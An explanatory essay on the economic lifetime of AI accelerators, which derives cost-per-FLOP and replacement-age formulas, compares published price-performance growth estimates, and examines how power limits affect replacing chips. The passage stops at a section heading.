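# The economic lifetime of GPUs and the cost of compute in AI forecasting

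## What a chip's lifetime has to do with the price of computation

A computer chip's economic lifetime is how long it earns more than it costs to run, counting what its electricity and space could earn if used for something else. Most of the chips that matter for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw images, which takes many small, independent calculations, and neural networks need the same sort of arithmetic. Google makes a rival kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and all such chips are called accelerators. The four largest American cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, most of it on data centres and the accelerators inside them, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). How much computation that money buys depends partly on how many years the chips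 stay worth running.

Researchers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

Nvidia's H100 accelerator has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s (roughly 10^15) on 16-bit numbers, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. On ordinary 32-bit numbers, the same chip is about fifteen times slower. Chips also run below their peak in real work because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from neighbouring chips. The share of the peak that does useful work is called utilisation, and Epoch AI puts it at between 20% and 70% for training.

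In training, a developer adjusts an AI model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats training as a fixed cost because a developer can copy a trained model any number of times. It treats inference as a cost that recurs with every use.

Forecasters care about the quantity of computation because more of it in training has so far produced more capable models. The best-known forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI of roughly human ability and when someone could afford it. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim calculates what a developer can afford by multiplying three factors: the dollars the developer will spend on the final training run,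 the FLOP each dollar buys, and an adjustment for better algorithms. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a $100 million run gets 10^26 FLOP before the adjustment for algorithms.

Forecasters still work this way. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of Cotra's error to algorithms improving far faster than she assumed, and finds her growth rates for spending and for FLOP per dollar fairly close. It also multiplies by the length of the training run, a factor she had left out. The phrase "FLOP per dollar" is awkward because money buys chips, and the number of operations a chip performs depends on how long it runs.

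### A dollar buys speed

The usual measure of progress in chips is price-performance, the FLOP/s a buyer gets per dollar of purchase price after inflation. It has risen quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts the same measure, which excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Multiplying price-performance by a budget gives a speed, in FLOP/s. To convert that speed into an amount of computation, a forecaster has to choose a lifetime for the chip, in seconds of running time.

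Reports assume different lifetimes for a chip, and the assumption is easy to miss. Epoch AI's 2023 report follows Cotra in spreading a chip's price over two years. *Current FLOPS prices*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2015 and later updated with 2017 prices, uses three. The best performer per dollar in Epoch AI's 32-bit data was a gaming card from AMD, at 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar over two years. Over three years, it would give 6.3 × 10^18. Changing this one assumption therefore raises the estimate by half, a gain that takes hardware designers more than a year at the rates of progress Epoch AI measured.

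*GATE* avoids choosing a lifetime by measuring how much computation a dollar buys per year. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at full speed, so a dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP per year. This unit is cleaner, but anyone who wants the price of a single operation still has to specify how many years the chip lasts.

### The cost of one operation

The basic formula spreads the purchase over the chip's life, adds the yearly running cost, and divides by the useful work done in a year:

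cost per FLOP = (P/T + c) / (FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds in a year)

Here P is the purchase price, T the lifetime in years and c the yearly running cost.

An illustrative chip, modelled loosely on the H100, has a P of $40,000, a c of $2,500, a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40%. The price is higher than *GATE*'s $30,000 because it includes installation, meaning the chip's share of the server and the network around it. In 2015 AI Impacts found that one complete server cost 36% more than the four processors inside it, and the same mark-up on $30,000 gives about $41,000. Electricity accounts for about $600 of the $2,500 yearly running cost, since an H100 drawing its rated 700 watts all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, at ten cents each. The rest covers cooling, the server's other components, floor space and repairs.

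A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this chip does about 1.26 × 10^22 useful FLOP a year. What they cost depends on T:

| Lifetime | Purchase cost per year | Running cost per year | Total per year | Cost of 10^18 FLOP | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $20,000 | $2,500 | $22,500 | $1.78 | 5.6 × 10^17 |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 | $0.99 | 1.0 × 10^18 |
| 6 years | $6,700 | $2,500 | $9,200 | $0.73 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

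A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $178 million if chips last two years and $73 million if they last six. Tripling the lifetime cuts the cost by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 3, because the owner pays running costs every year however long the chip lasts. Extending the lifetime from two years to four saves $10,000 a year per chip, but extending it from four to six saves only $3,300. Even a chip that lasted forever would cost about 20 cents per 10^18 FLOP to run.

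Utilisation, like lifetime, is an uncertain number in the formula. If the four-year chip ran at 20% utilisation, 10^18 FLOP would cost $1.98, compared with $0.57 at 70%. That 3.5-fold spread is wider than the one in the table, so two analysts may disagree about the price of computation even if they agree about how long chips last.

The formula also ignores interest on the money tied up in the chip and assumes the chip has no resale value at the end of its life. It values an operation in the sixth year the same as one in the first, although by the sixth year owners of newer chips will be selling identical operations for much less. Because of this fall in price, a chip's specifications alone don't determine T.

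### Three meanings of "lifetime"

A chip's physical lifetime is how long it works before it fails beyond repair. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost in the accounts. Both can differ from the chip's economic lifetime.

Suppose the illustrative chip has a physical lifetime of nine years, meaning it would run that long before failing. Its owner spreads the cost over an accounting life of six years, in line with the "roughly five or six" that Fortune (2026) reports for the big cloud companies. The chip's economic lifetime is five years, because by then newer chips do so much more with the same electricity and rack space that the owner earns more by replacing the chip with one of them. When the owner removes the chip, its book value is still about $6,700.

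The cost formula needs the chip's economic lifetime of five years, which gives a cost of $10,500 a year. Using the accounting life instead would underestimate the cost of computation by 13%, and using the physical lifetime would underestimate it by about a third.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran Titan, a supercomputer with thousands of Nvidia GPUs, from 2012 to 2019. Goedecke writes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that Titan could have kept running, but that money and maintenance effort were better spent on its successor. Goedecke also compares Nvidia's A100 with the newer B100, which supposedly draws twice the power and does five times the work. An operator who cannot get more electricity would get two and a half times the output by replacing A100s with B100s, but one with spare power and little cash has no such reason to discard working A100s. A chip's economic lifetime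 can therefore depend on its operator's power supply and budget.

Much of the public argument about AI chips confuses these meanings. Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, gives them a useful life of one to three years and cites both physical wear and obsolescence, which need separate evidence. The figure for wear comes from an unnamed Google architect, whose remark Goedecke traces to a screenshot, apparently of a paid interview, that an anonymous investor posted on Twitter. For obsolescence, Kshirsagar cites a newer Nvidia chip that is four to five times faster than the H100 at inference. An old chip is still worth running, even when a faster one is available, as long as it brings in more than its upkeep and the value of its slot.

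*Fortune* offers a stricter test, by which an asset is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly share of the purchase price and the return that investors require. This is a good test of whether the purchase was wise but a poor guide to when to switch the chip off, because the owner cannot recover the purchase money by stopping. Suppose the illustrative chip earns $7,000 in its fourth year. On a six-year schedule it fails the test, since its running costs and share of the purchase price total $9,200 even before counting investors' return. Yet it leaves its owner $4,500 better off that year than an empty slot would. Removing it would be justified only if the owner had a more profitable use for the slot or a good enough offer for the chip.

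### What an ageing chip is worth

Economic depreciation is the fall in an asset's market value as it ages, whatever its owner's accounts show. The economists Hulten and Wykoff estimated it for shops, factories, warehouses and other buildings from the prices buyers had paid for new and used ones. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis applies a similar idea when it values the nation's equipment and buildings. *Accounting for Obsolescence* describes the total as an estimate of what those assets would sell for if there were markets for them. A fall in price reflects both wear and obsolescence, and the price alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

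A chip's economic depreciation is closely linked to its economic lifetime. A sensible buyer pays no more for a used chip than it can still earn above its running costs, so its price drops to scrap value when those earnings run out. But the price need not fall by the same amount every year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) assumes that a chip loses value as fast as newer ones improve, which leaves it at about 72% of its purchase price after a year. The illustrative $40,000 chip would then be worth about $29,000, a loss of $11,000, compared with a loss of $6,700 under a six-year accounting schedule. The 72% figure comes from the trend in price-performance, not from resale prices, so it estimates what the market ought to do.

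A trained AI model never wears out, so it loses market share only through obsolescence. Zhang and colleagues followed model versions on an online marketplace and found that a leading version lost half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks. But among leading versions still on sale a year later, the typical one's dollar revenue was only about 8% lower than before, because the whole market had grown roughly twelvefold. Chips are a different asset, and the researchers warn against applying a model's lifetime to a chip, or the reverse, but an old chip could likewise fall far behind the newest hardware and still earn well because demand for computation has grown so much.

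Whether that happens depends on what determines a chip's economic lifetime. A forecaster also needs to know how much a change in that lifetime would change the forecast.

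## How fast chips improve per dollar and per watt

The owner of a working chip has a reason to replace it once the same money buys a much faster one. How soon that happens depends on g, the yearly growth rate of price-performance. The formula for the best age to replace a chip also includes g. Published estimates of g range from about 0.16 to 0.40, and much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers measured.

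Researchers measuring these trends first have to choose which chips to count. They can give every chip model the same weight, including gaming cards, or weight each by how much buyers spent on it. Finding prices is harder, because Nvidia usually announces no official price for a data-centre chip and large customers negotiate their own. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) omits roughly a third of its 102 chips from the per-dollar analysis for lack of a reliable price. For one of its series, Epoch AI takes an eighth of the price of a complete eight-GPU server, which includes the cost of networking. For its newest series, it estimates what buyers were paying for the chip alone when it began shipping in volume.

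Estimates also differ in whether they adjust for inflation. Our World in Data adjusts using US consumer prices because no price index exists for AI goods, so its figures reflect what else the money could have bought. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not adjust. Adjusting raises Epoch AI's newest growth rate from 45% to 49% a year.

Speed per dollar or per watt is nearly always calculated from the theoretical peak speed on the chip's data sheet for one number format. A chip usually works about twice as fast when each number has half as many bits, so the choice of format can matter more than everything else.

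Researchers also report their results in different units. If price-performance grows as e^(gt), with t in years, then

g = 0.693 / doubling time = 2.303 × orders of magnitude per year

where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Growth over one year is e^g − 1. A doubling time of 2.46 years therefore means a g of 0.28, or 0.122 orders of magnitude a year, or 32.5% a year. The 0.14 orders of magnitude a year at which Cottier and colleagues depreciate chips is a g of 0.32. Falling prices need one more step. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a FLOP/s falls 24% a year. Each dollar then buys 1/0.76 = 1.32 times as much as the year before, so price-performance rises by 32%.

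### Estimates from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Bergal estimated that the 32-bit price-performance of GPUs doubled every 4.4 years. Bergal's estimates were 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for a 16-bit instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch AI later attributed the 1.8-year estimate to a fit through only nine data points.

A 2022 Epoch AI study merged two older datasets to cover 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), close to the 2.5 years in Cotra's biological anchors report. For the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13, so the difference could be chance. Epoch AI also suspected that the faster rate reflected laboratories starting to buy better cards.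 It considered any doubling time under two years or over three implausible.

Epoch AI's newest estimate, which uses a different method, is that performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the accelerators sold by the money spent on them, so a chip that sold in large numbers counts for much more than one that few people bought. The 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which corresponds to growth of 66% to 36% a year.

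Del Sozzo and colleagues study only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from 2007 to 2025. They fit exponential growth to the data and find that speed on 16-bit numbers rose 62% a year while release prices rose 15%, so speed per dollar rose 41% a year. On 32-bit numbers, speed per dollar rose 31% a year.

| Estimate | Chips and format | Doubling time (years) | Orders of magnitude a year | g | Growth a year |
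|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal, 2019 | GPUs, 32-bit | 4.4 | 0.068 | 0.16 | 17% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2.46 | 0.122 | 0.28 | 32.5% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 machine-learning GPUs, 32-bit | 2.07 | 0.146 | 0.33 | 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2.5 | 0.118 | 0.27 | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2.0 | 0.149 | 0.34 | 41% |
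| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Accelerators sold, weighted by spending | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 49% |

The two newest estimates are closer than they look. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for inflation, so their 41% is comparable to Epoch AI's unadjusted 45%. For chips that AI companies buy, a g between 0.34 and 0.40 fits the recent data better than 0.28. The slower rate may still suit long forecasts, because Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

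### How the number format changes the answer

Nvidia's P100 of 2016 sold for about $5,700 and its H100 of 2022 for about $34,000. The P100 has a peak of 19 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about half that on 32-bit ones. These are the gains per dollar over the six years between them, before inflation:

| Arithmetic | P100 (trillion FLOP/s) | H100 (trillion FLOP/s) | Gain per dollar | g | Doubling time |
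|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit on both | 9.5 | 67 | 1.2× | 0.03 | 25 years |
| 16-bit on both | 19 | 990 | 8.7× | 0.36 | 1.9 years |
| 16-bit on the P100, 8-bit on the H100 | 19 | 1,980 | 17× | 0.48 | 1.5 years |

Adjusting for inflation would add about 0.03 to each g. Over six years, performance per dollar hardly improved for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which some scientific programs need. Buyers who could move an AI model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers got seventeen times as much performance per dollar, the same gain Epoch AI quotes for this pair.

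Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from tensor cores, circuits that Nvidia introduced in 2017 to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Each of the first tensor cores performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, while an ordinary core performs one. Epoch AI had earlier fitted separate trends to ordinary cores and tensor cores and found that price-performance grew about 30% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a single trend to both, using tensor-core figures for every chip that has them, which is one reason their 16-bit rate is higher. They argue that a designer can trade one kind of core for the other because both take up the same silicon area.

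That is a fair description of what buyers got. It is a less safe guide to the future, because tensor cores can be introduced only once. Tensor cores and Nvidia's first 16-bit circuits, which came out in 2016, together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Spread over eighteen years, a tenfold gain adds about 0.13 a year, more than a third of the 0.34 in the table. Anyone who extends the 0.34 rate for another decade is assuming that chip designers will find another improvement as large.

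According to Epoch AI, there is also little or no room left to speed up chips by using smaller number formats, since common formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch's newest series adjusts for format by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so replacing one 8-bit operation with two 4-bit ones doesn't raise the chip's score. The adjustment doesn't remove the whole effect. Nvidia's 2025 B300 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones, about three times as many instead of twice. Its score is therefore 3.5 times that of an H100 if the B300 works in 4 bits and 2.3 times if both chips work in 8. A developer whose training run needs 8-bit or 16-bit numbers gets only the smaller gain.

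The most extreme figure comes from "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2024 version, AI chips become a thousand times faster in eight years, or 138% faster each year. It compares 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on the B200, and assumes that half the numbers are zeros, which the B200 can skip. Removing a factor of four for the lower precision and two for the skipped zeros leaves a gain of about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Both figures measure speed alone and don't account for the B200's much higher price.

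### Memory

Peak FLOP/s can also mislead because chips often have to wait for data from memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, grew only about 8% a year per dollar, doubling about every nine years. For work that depends entirely on bandwidth, an old chip therefore falls behind far more slowly than any g in the table suggests.

But recent evidence suggests that FLOP/s understates how fast chips are improving at inference. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips on their memory and the links between them as well as on FLOP/s. Li combines these ratings with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while FLOP/s grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of FLOP/s thus came with about 1.8 times as much inference capacity as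 a year earlier. Old chips rented out for running agents may therefore be outclassed sooner than their FLOP/s would imply.

### Profit margins and generations

Price-performance can rise even when the chip stays the same. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so after inflation, a dollar spent on an H100 bought about 25% more computing performance at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023.

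Performance per dollar also depends on who sells the chip. Nvidia's prices include a large profit, whereas Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and pay their manufacturing partners a smaller margin. Epoch AI treats what Google and Amazon pay as the price of their chips. By this measure, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 2.5 times the performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. A customer renting the TPU from Google would also pay Google's margin, so would gain less. If spending moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, measured performance per dollar would jump, and forecasters would have to decide whether to count that as progress.

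Buyers get little improvement between chip generations. Nvidia released Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Blackwell Ultra in 2025. Epoch AI's measure rose only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, while the H100 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips replaced it. A trend fitted to the first period alone would give a g of about 0.06, and one fitted to the second would give about 0.7. The 49% average comes from twelve quarters that contain one big step, so a slightly different start or end date could change it considerably. Del Sozzo and colleagues' data are less sensitive to this because they cover eighteen years, but they include chips that predate modern AI.

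GPU owners also don't see chips improve at a smooth rate g. Someone who bought H100s in early 2023 had almost no better option for more than a year, and then one became available with about twice the performance per dollar.

### Performance per watt

Chips have also become more energy-efficient. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that FLOP/s per watt has doubled about every two years, and reports 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt for the H100 on 16-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues get a higher annual rate, 55%, for the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, partly because they again combine ordinary cores and tensor cores in one trend. Whole supercomputers have improved more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts their gain at 34% a year, almost all of it from better chips.

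At ordinary electricity prices, better energy efficiency saves little money. Electricity is only about 5% of the illustrative chip's yearly cost over a four-year life, so a chip that did the same work on half the power would save its owner $300 a year.

Efficiency matters much more when an operator cannot get more power at any reasonable price. A data centre with 100 megawatts for its accelerators can run about 143,000 H100s at their rated 700 watts, with a combined peak of 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Buying more H100s would not raise this total, but replacing them with more efficient chips would. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the chips on sale four years later would get 3.8 times as much computation from the same 100 megawatts. At 34% a year, they would get 3.2 times as much. Each old chip still running would then use power that could produce more computation in a newer one.

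If performance per watt grows faster than performance per dollar, each dollar of chips needs less electricity over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply that this is happening, but Epoch AI finds the two growing at about the same rate, so that watts per dollar have stayed roughly flat. The hardware cost of the leading supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year and their power needs doubled each year, which supports Epoch AI's finding. On that evidence, a forecaster who expects spending on chips to double should expect the chips' power needs to roughly double too.

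### The price of a chip's speed and the price of an answer

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the cost of hardware. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year on average. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with a little under 50-fold at the average rate. Hardware improvement of 49% a year would account for less than a twofold fall over the same period.

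*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, five- to tenfold a year, and attributes it to market forces, better algorithms and better hardware. If the 13-fold figure is right and hardware accounts for a factor of 1.49, everything else accounts for a factor of nearly nine.

Using a benchmark figure like this in place of g would make chips appear obsolete within months. An algorithm that produces the same result with a tenth of the arithmetic usually runs on both new and five-year-old chips, so it makes both more productive and leaves the old chip about as far behind as before. The exception is software that depends on a number format the old chip lacks, such as a 4-bit format on an H100.

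## When it pays to replace a chip

A chip's economic lifetime depends on its running cost, how much it earns when new, and how fast those earnings fall. Competition between chip owners determines the initial earnings, and progress in hardware determines how fast they fall.

### Deriving the lifetime

Suppose that anyone can buy as many new chips as they like. Each year's chips cost the same to buy and run as the previous year's but do more work, so price-performance grows at rate g. Owners of newer chips can undercut everyone else, and the market price of computation falls at rate g too. An existing chip does the same work every year and sells it for less and less. If it earns at a yearly rate of R0 when new, then after t years it earns

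R0 · e^(−gt)

The running cost stays at c a year. The owner retires the chip at age T, when its earnings have fallen to c. Setting R0 · e^(−gT) equal to c gives

T = (1/g) · ln(R0/c)

Competition fixes R0. If chips earned more than investors need, people would buy more of them and the price of computation would drop. If chips earned less, purchases would stop until the price recovered. So a new chip's earnings, after running costs and discounted at the interest rate i, must add up to its purchase price:

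∫ from 0 to T of (R0 · e^(−gt) − c) · e^(−it) dt = P

Replacing R0 with c · e^(gT) and integrating leaves an equation in which only T is unknown:

e^(gT) · (1 − e^(−(g+i)T)) / (g+i) − (1 − e^(−iT)) / i = P/c

In general T has to be found by trial. For the illustrative chip, P/c is 40,000/2,500, or 16. With g at 0.3 and interest at 10%, a T of 7.3 makes the first term 21.1 and the second 5.2, which is close enough. These are the solutions for other values:

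| g | Running cost per year | Starting earnings per year (R0) | R0/c | Lifetime (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2,500 | $12,500 | 5.0 | 16.1 years |
| 0.3 | $2,500 | $22,400 | 9.0 | 7.3 years |
| 0.5 | $2,500 | $31,500 | 12.6 | 5.1 years |
| 0.3 | $8,000 | $33,000 | 4.1 | 4.7 years |

Faster progress shortens a chip's life, but when g rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, the lifetime falls only by a factor of about three. The lifetime falls less than g rises because buyers who expect prices to fall quickly won't invest unless the chip earns a lot at the start, and higher starting earnings take longer to fall to $2,500. The g of 0.34 to 0.40 that fits recent purchases gives a lifetime of 6.7 to 5.9 years, and the lower long-run g of 0.28 gives 7.7 years.

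Higher running costs shorten a chip's economic life because its earnings fall to the level of those costs sooner. If running costs are $8,000 a year, the owner retires the chip when it still earns about a quarter of what it earned when new.

Surprisingly, higher interest rates slightly lengthen a chip's economic lifetime. With g at 0.3, the lifetime is 6.9 years at no interest and 7.7 years at 20%. Higher rates lead people to buy fewer chips, so computation costs more and old chips stay profitable for longer.

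The running cost of $2,500 a year is reasonable for an owner who rents data-centre space. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for space and only five cents for power. Zeoli uses the same rate for an H100 running 6,132 hours a year, which comes to $2,450. An owner who also pays for space during idle hours would spend about $3,500 a year, which would shorten the chip's lifetime from 7.3 years to 6.5.

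The formula also works for an old chip. Its remaining life is ln(R/c)/g, where R is what it earns now, and neither its age nor its original price matters. By Zeoli's figures, a six-year-old A100 in 2026 earned about three times its running cost. If its earnings fell at a rate of 0.3 a year from then on, it would be worth running for another 3.7 years.

### What the chip is worth as it ages

A chip's value at any age is the discounted sum of its remaining earnings. With g at 0.3, the $40,000 chip is worth $26,400 after one year, $16,700 after two, $9,900 after three, $5,300 after four and about $700 after six. Its value falls steeply at first, then levels off as it approaches zero at 7.3 years.

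The chip loses fewer dollars of value each year but a larger percentage of what remains, from 34% in the first year to 70% in the sixth. The running cost doesn't fall as the chip ages, so it takes a growing share of the chip's earnings. If the chip cost nothing to run, its owner would never retire it, and it would lose a steady 26% of its value a year, exactly as fast as new chips improve. Depreciating a chip at the rate of hardware progress, as Cottier and colleagues do, therefore understates the loss.

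Economists saw this pattern in earlier computers. In *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002), Whelan derived the same lifetime equation for business computers that need paid support and tested it on Stephen Oliner's estimates of how mainframes, storage devices and terminals lost value. Their rates of loss rose with age, and for mainframes the model's error was about a sixth of the error from assuming a constant rate. Wear probably doesn't explain the rise, because IBM sold the machines with contracts that covered repairs. Printers lost value at a roughly constant rate, but the model predicts little acceleration for them because printer technology was improving slowly.

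Second-hand GPU prices also fall faster with age, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running AI models on discarded chips. By March 2026, nearly eight years after release, a V100 had lost 99.4% of its price and sold for $60. The A100, released two years later, had lost 84.2%. This pattern fits the model, but the A100 kept 16% of its price, while the model with g at 0.3 predicts about 2% for a chip of that age.

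A chip's value also falls long before its output does. Whelan compares a computer to a light bulb that loses resale value every year but burns at full power throughout its ten-year life. At four years old, the illustrative chip has lost 87% of its value but still runs as fast as when it was new. Whelan found that the stock of computers in use in 1997, measured by what they could do, was 24% to 72% larger than official figures based on market value, depending on the type of machine. An estimate of how much computation exists should likewise count the FLOP/s in service rather than the chips' resale value.

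### Why a better chip doesn't retire an old one

When the illustrative chip is four years old, a new one costs $40,000 and does 3.3 times as much work. Each year, the old chip still earns $6,700 and costs $2,500 to run.

The $40,000 already spent on the old chip is a sunk cost and should play no part in the decision. The owner has not yet spent the $40,000 for the new chip, so the owner should compare the full cost of the new chip with only the running cost of the old one.

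In its first months, the new chip costs its owner $22,400 a year, made up of $2,500 in running costs, $4,000 in interest and $15,900 in lost value. It does 3.3 times the work of the old chip, so doing the old chip's work on it costs $6,700 a year. The old chip does that work for $2,500, so the owner should keep it and, if there is demand, buy the new one as well. Replacement pays only when a new chip at the same price does nine times the work of the old one, because $22,400 divided by nine is about $2,500. At a g of 0.3, that takes 7.3 years, which is the lifetime in the table.

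The four- to fivefold gain in speed that Kshirsagar cites as evidence of obsolescence is about half the required ninefold improvement. Even if the faster chip cost no more than the old one, the illustrative chip would still earn about $5,000 a year, twice its running cost. In practice, faster chips have cost more.

Bitcoin mining machines have had short lives under the same rule. According to *Depreciation* (2025), a post on the blog DSHR, analysts put their economic life at about 16 months, while miners depreciated them over five years. A machine became obsolete once the Bitcoin it mined was worth less than the cost of its electricity, and new machines used far less electricity for the same work. The post predicts that AI chips will become obsolete in the same way. But electricity is a much smaller part of an AI chip's cost, so its owner has little reason to scrap it for a more efficient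 one while more power is available.

Sunk costs also matter if investment in AI collapses. Goedecke argues that providers short of cash would keep using their existing chips as long as those chips covered their running costs. This is a reply to some critics who expect that chips would wear out or become obsolete, nobody could afford new ones, and using AI would become very expensive. In the model, a halt to purchases would lengthen the lives of existing chips, because no new supply would push prices down. A fall in demand for AI would shorten their lives, so the lifetime would depend on which effect was larger.

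### When power or space is limited

So far we have assumed that an owner can add a new chip without removing an old one. In a data centre with no spare power, the owner has to remove the old one first. Keeping the old chip then costs more than c, because the owner also gives up the profit that a new chip would make in its place.

That profit is s dollars a year after subtracting the new chip's purchase, interest and running costs. The owner now retires the old chip when its earnings fall to c + s. The rest of the derivation stays the same, so the lifetime equation still holds with c + s in place of c. The last row of the table can therefore describe a chip that costs $2,500 a year to run and occupies a slot worth $5,500 a year. Its lifetime is 4.7 years, compared with 7.3 when slots are plentiful. A slot worth about $4,500 a year gives a lifetime of five years.

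Replacing chips after a very short time makes sense only if new ones are extraordinarily profitable. For the owner to retire a chip after three years, with g still at 0.3, the slot would have to be worth about $21,000 a year. A new $40,000 chip would then start out earning $58,000 a year and pay for itself within the first year. Chips have not been that profitable even in a shortage. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000 brought in about $35,000 in its first year, before running costs.

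*AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a limited power supply can justify retiring chips early. A provider with a fixed supply can replace old chips with new ones that bring in several times as much revenue per kilowatt. Once the gap in efficiency is large enough, according to the post, the old chips become uneconomical to run. The post cites an estimate that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 25 times more efficient than the previous generation. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a higher figure of up to 50 times the output per megawatt on one AI model, DeepSeek-R1.

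Rents give a way to check how much of this gain customers will pay for. On 7 September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200, a Blackwell chip, for $6.75, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at about 1,000, so a kilowatt powers 1.43 H100s or one B200. If customers rent both for 6,132 hours a year, and running costs are in proportion to power, a kilowatt of chips brings in:

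| Per kilowatt of chip power | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $4.69 | $6.75 |
| Rent per year | $28,700 | $41,400 |
| Running cost per year | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Left over per year | $25,200 | $37,800 |

The B200 brings in 44% more revenue per kilowatt, far less than 25 times as much. Large efficiency figures usually come from using the software and model that best suit the new chip, and the average customer seems to gain much less.

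The owner also has to buy the B200, which *Depreciation* prices at about $50,000 at its release, before installation. Replacing the H100s brings in an extra $12,600 a year at first. If rents for both chips then fell at a rate of 0.3 a year, the extra income would be worth about $32,000 today, so the owner would lose money by replacing working H100s even if they had no spare power.

Replacement would pay, however, if the owner could sell each H100 for more than about $13,000. The H100s would then go to somebody with spare power and keep running, so their economic lifetime would not be over. Princeton CITP objects that buyers of used chips also need cooling and expertise as well as power, and that most firms with all three are trying to sell. This objection is strong if every data centre is full, but weaker if the buyer has a building that can't support the latest equipment.

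Many data centres can't hold new chips. *Depreciation* reports that operators have been unable to install new AI systems in older data centres because each rack needs too much power and cooling. An old chip in one of these buildings isn't taking a slot that a new chip could use, so the slot adds nothing to the cost of keeping the old chip, even if the site has no spare power.

*GTC 2026 recap* (2026), an engineer's notes on Nvidia's annual conference, points out that "revenue per gigawatt" leaves out the price of the new chips and the cost of running them, and is calculated as if they worked at full capacity all year from the day they go on sale. The notes estimate that a new generation takes about a year to start earning, based on the gap between Microsoft's first working GB200 system and OpenAI's first model trained on that hardware. That is probably too long for chips that go straight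 to answering users' queries, but any delay is expensive when the old chips have to come out first. In the example above, leaving the kilowatt idle for three months would cost the owner $6,300, half of the first year's gain.

### When chips are scarce

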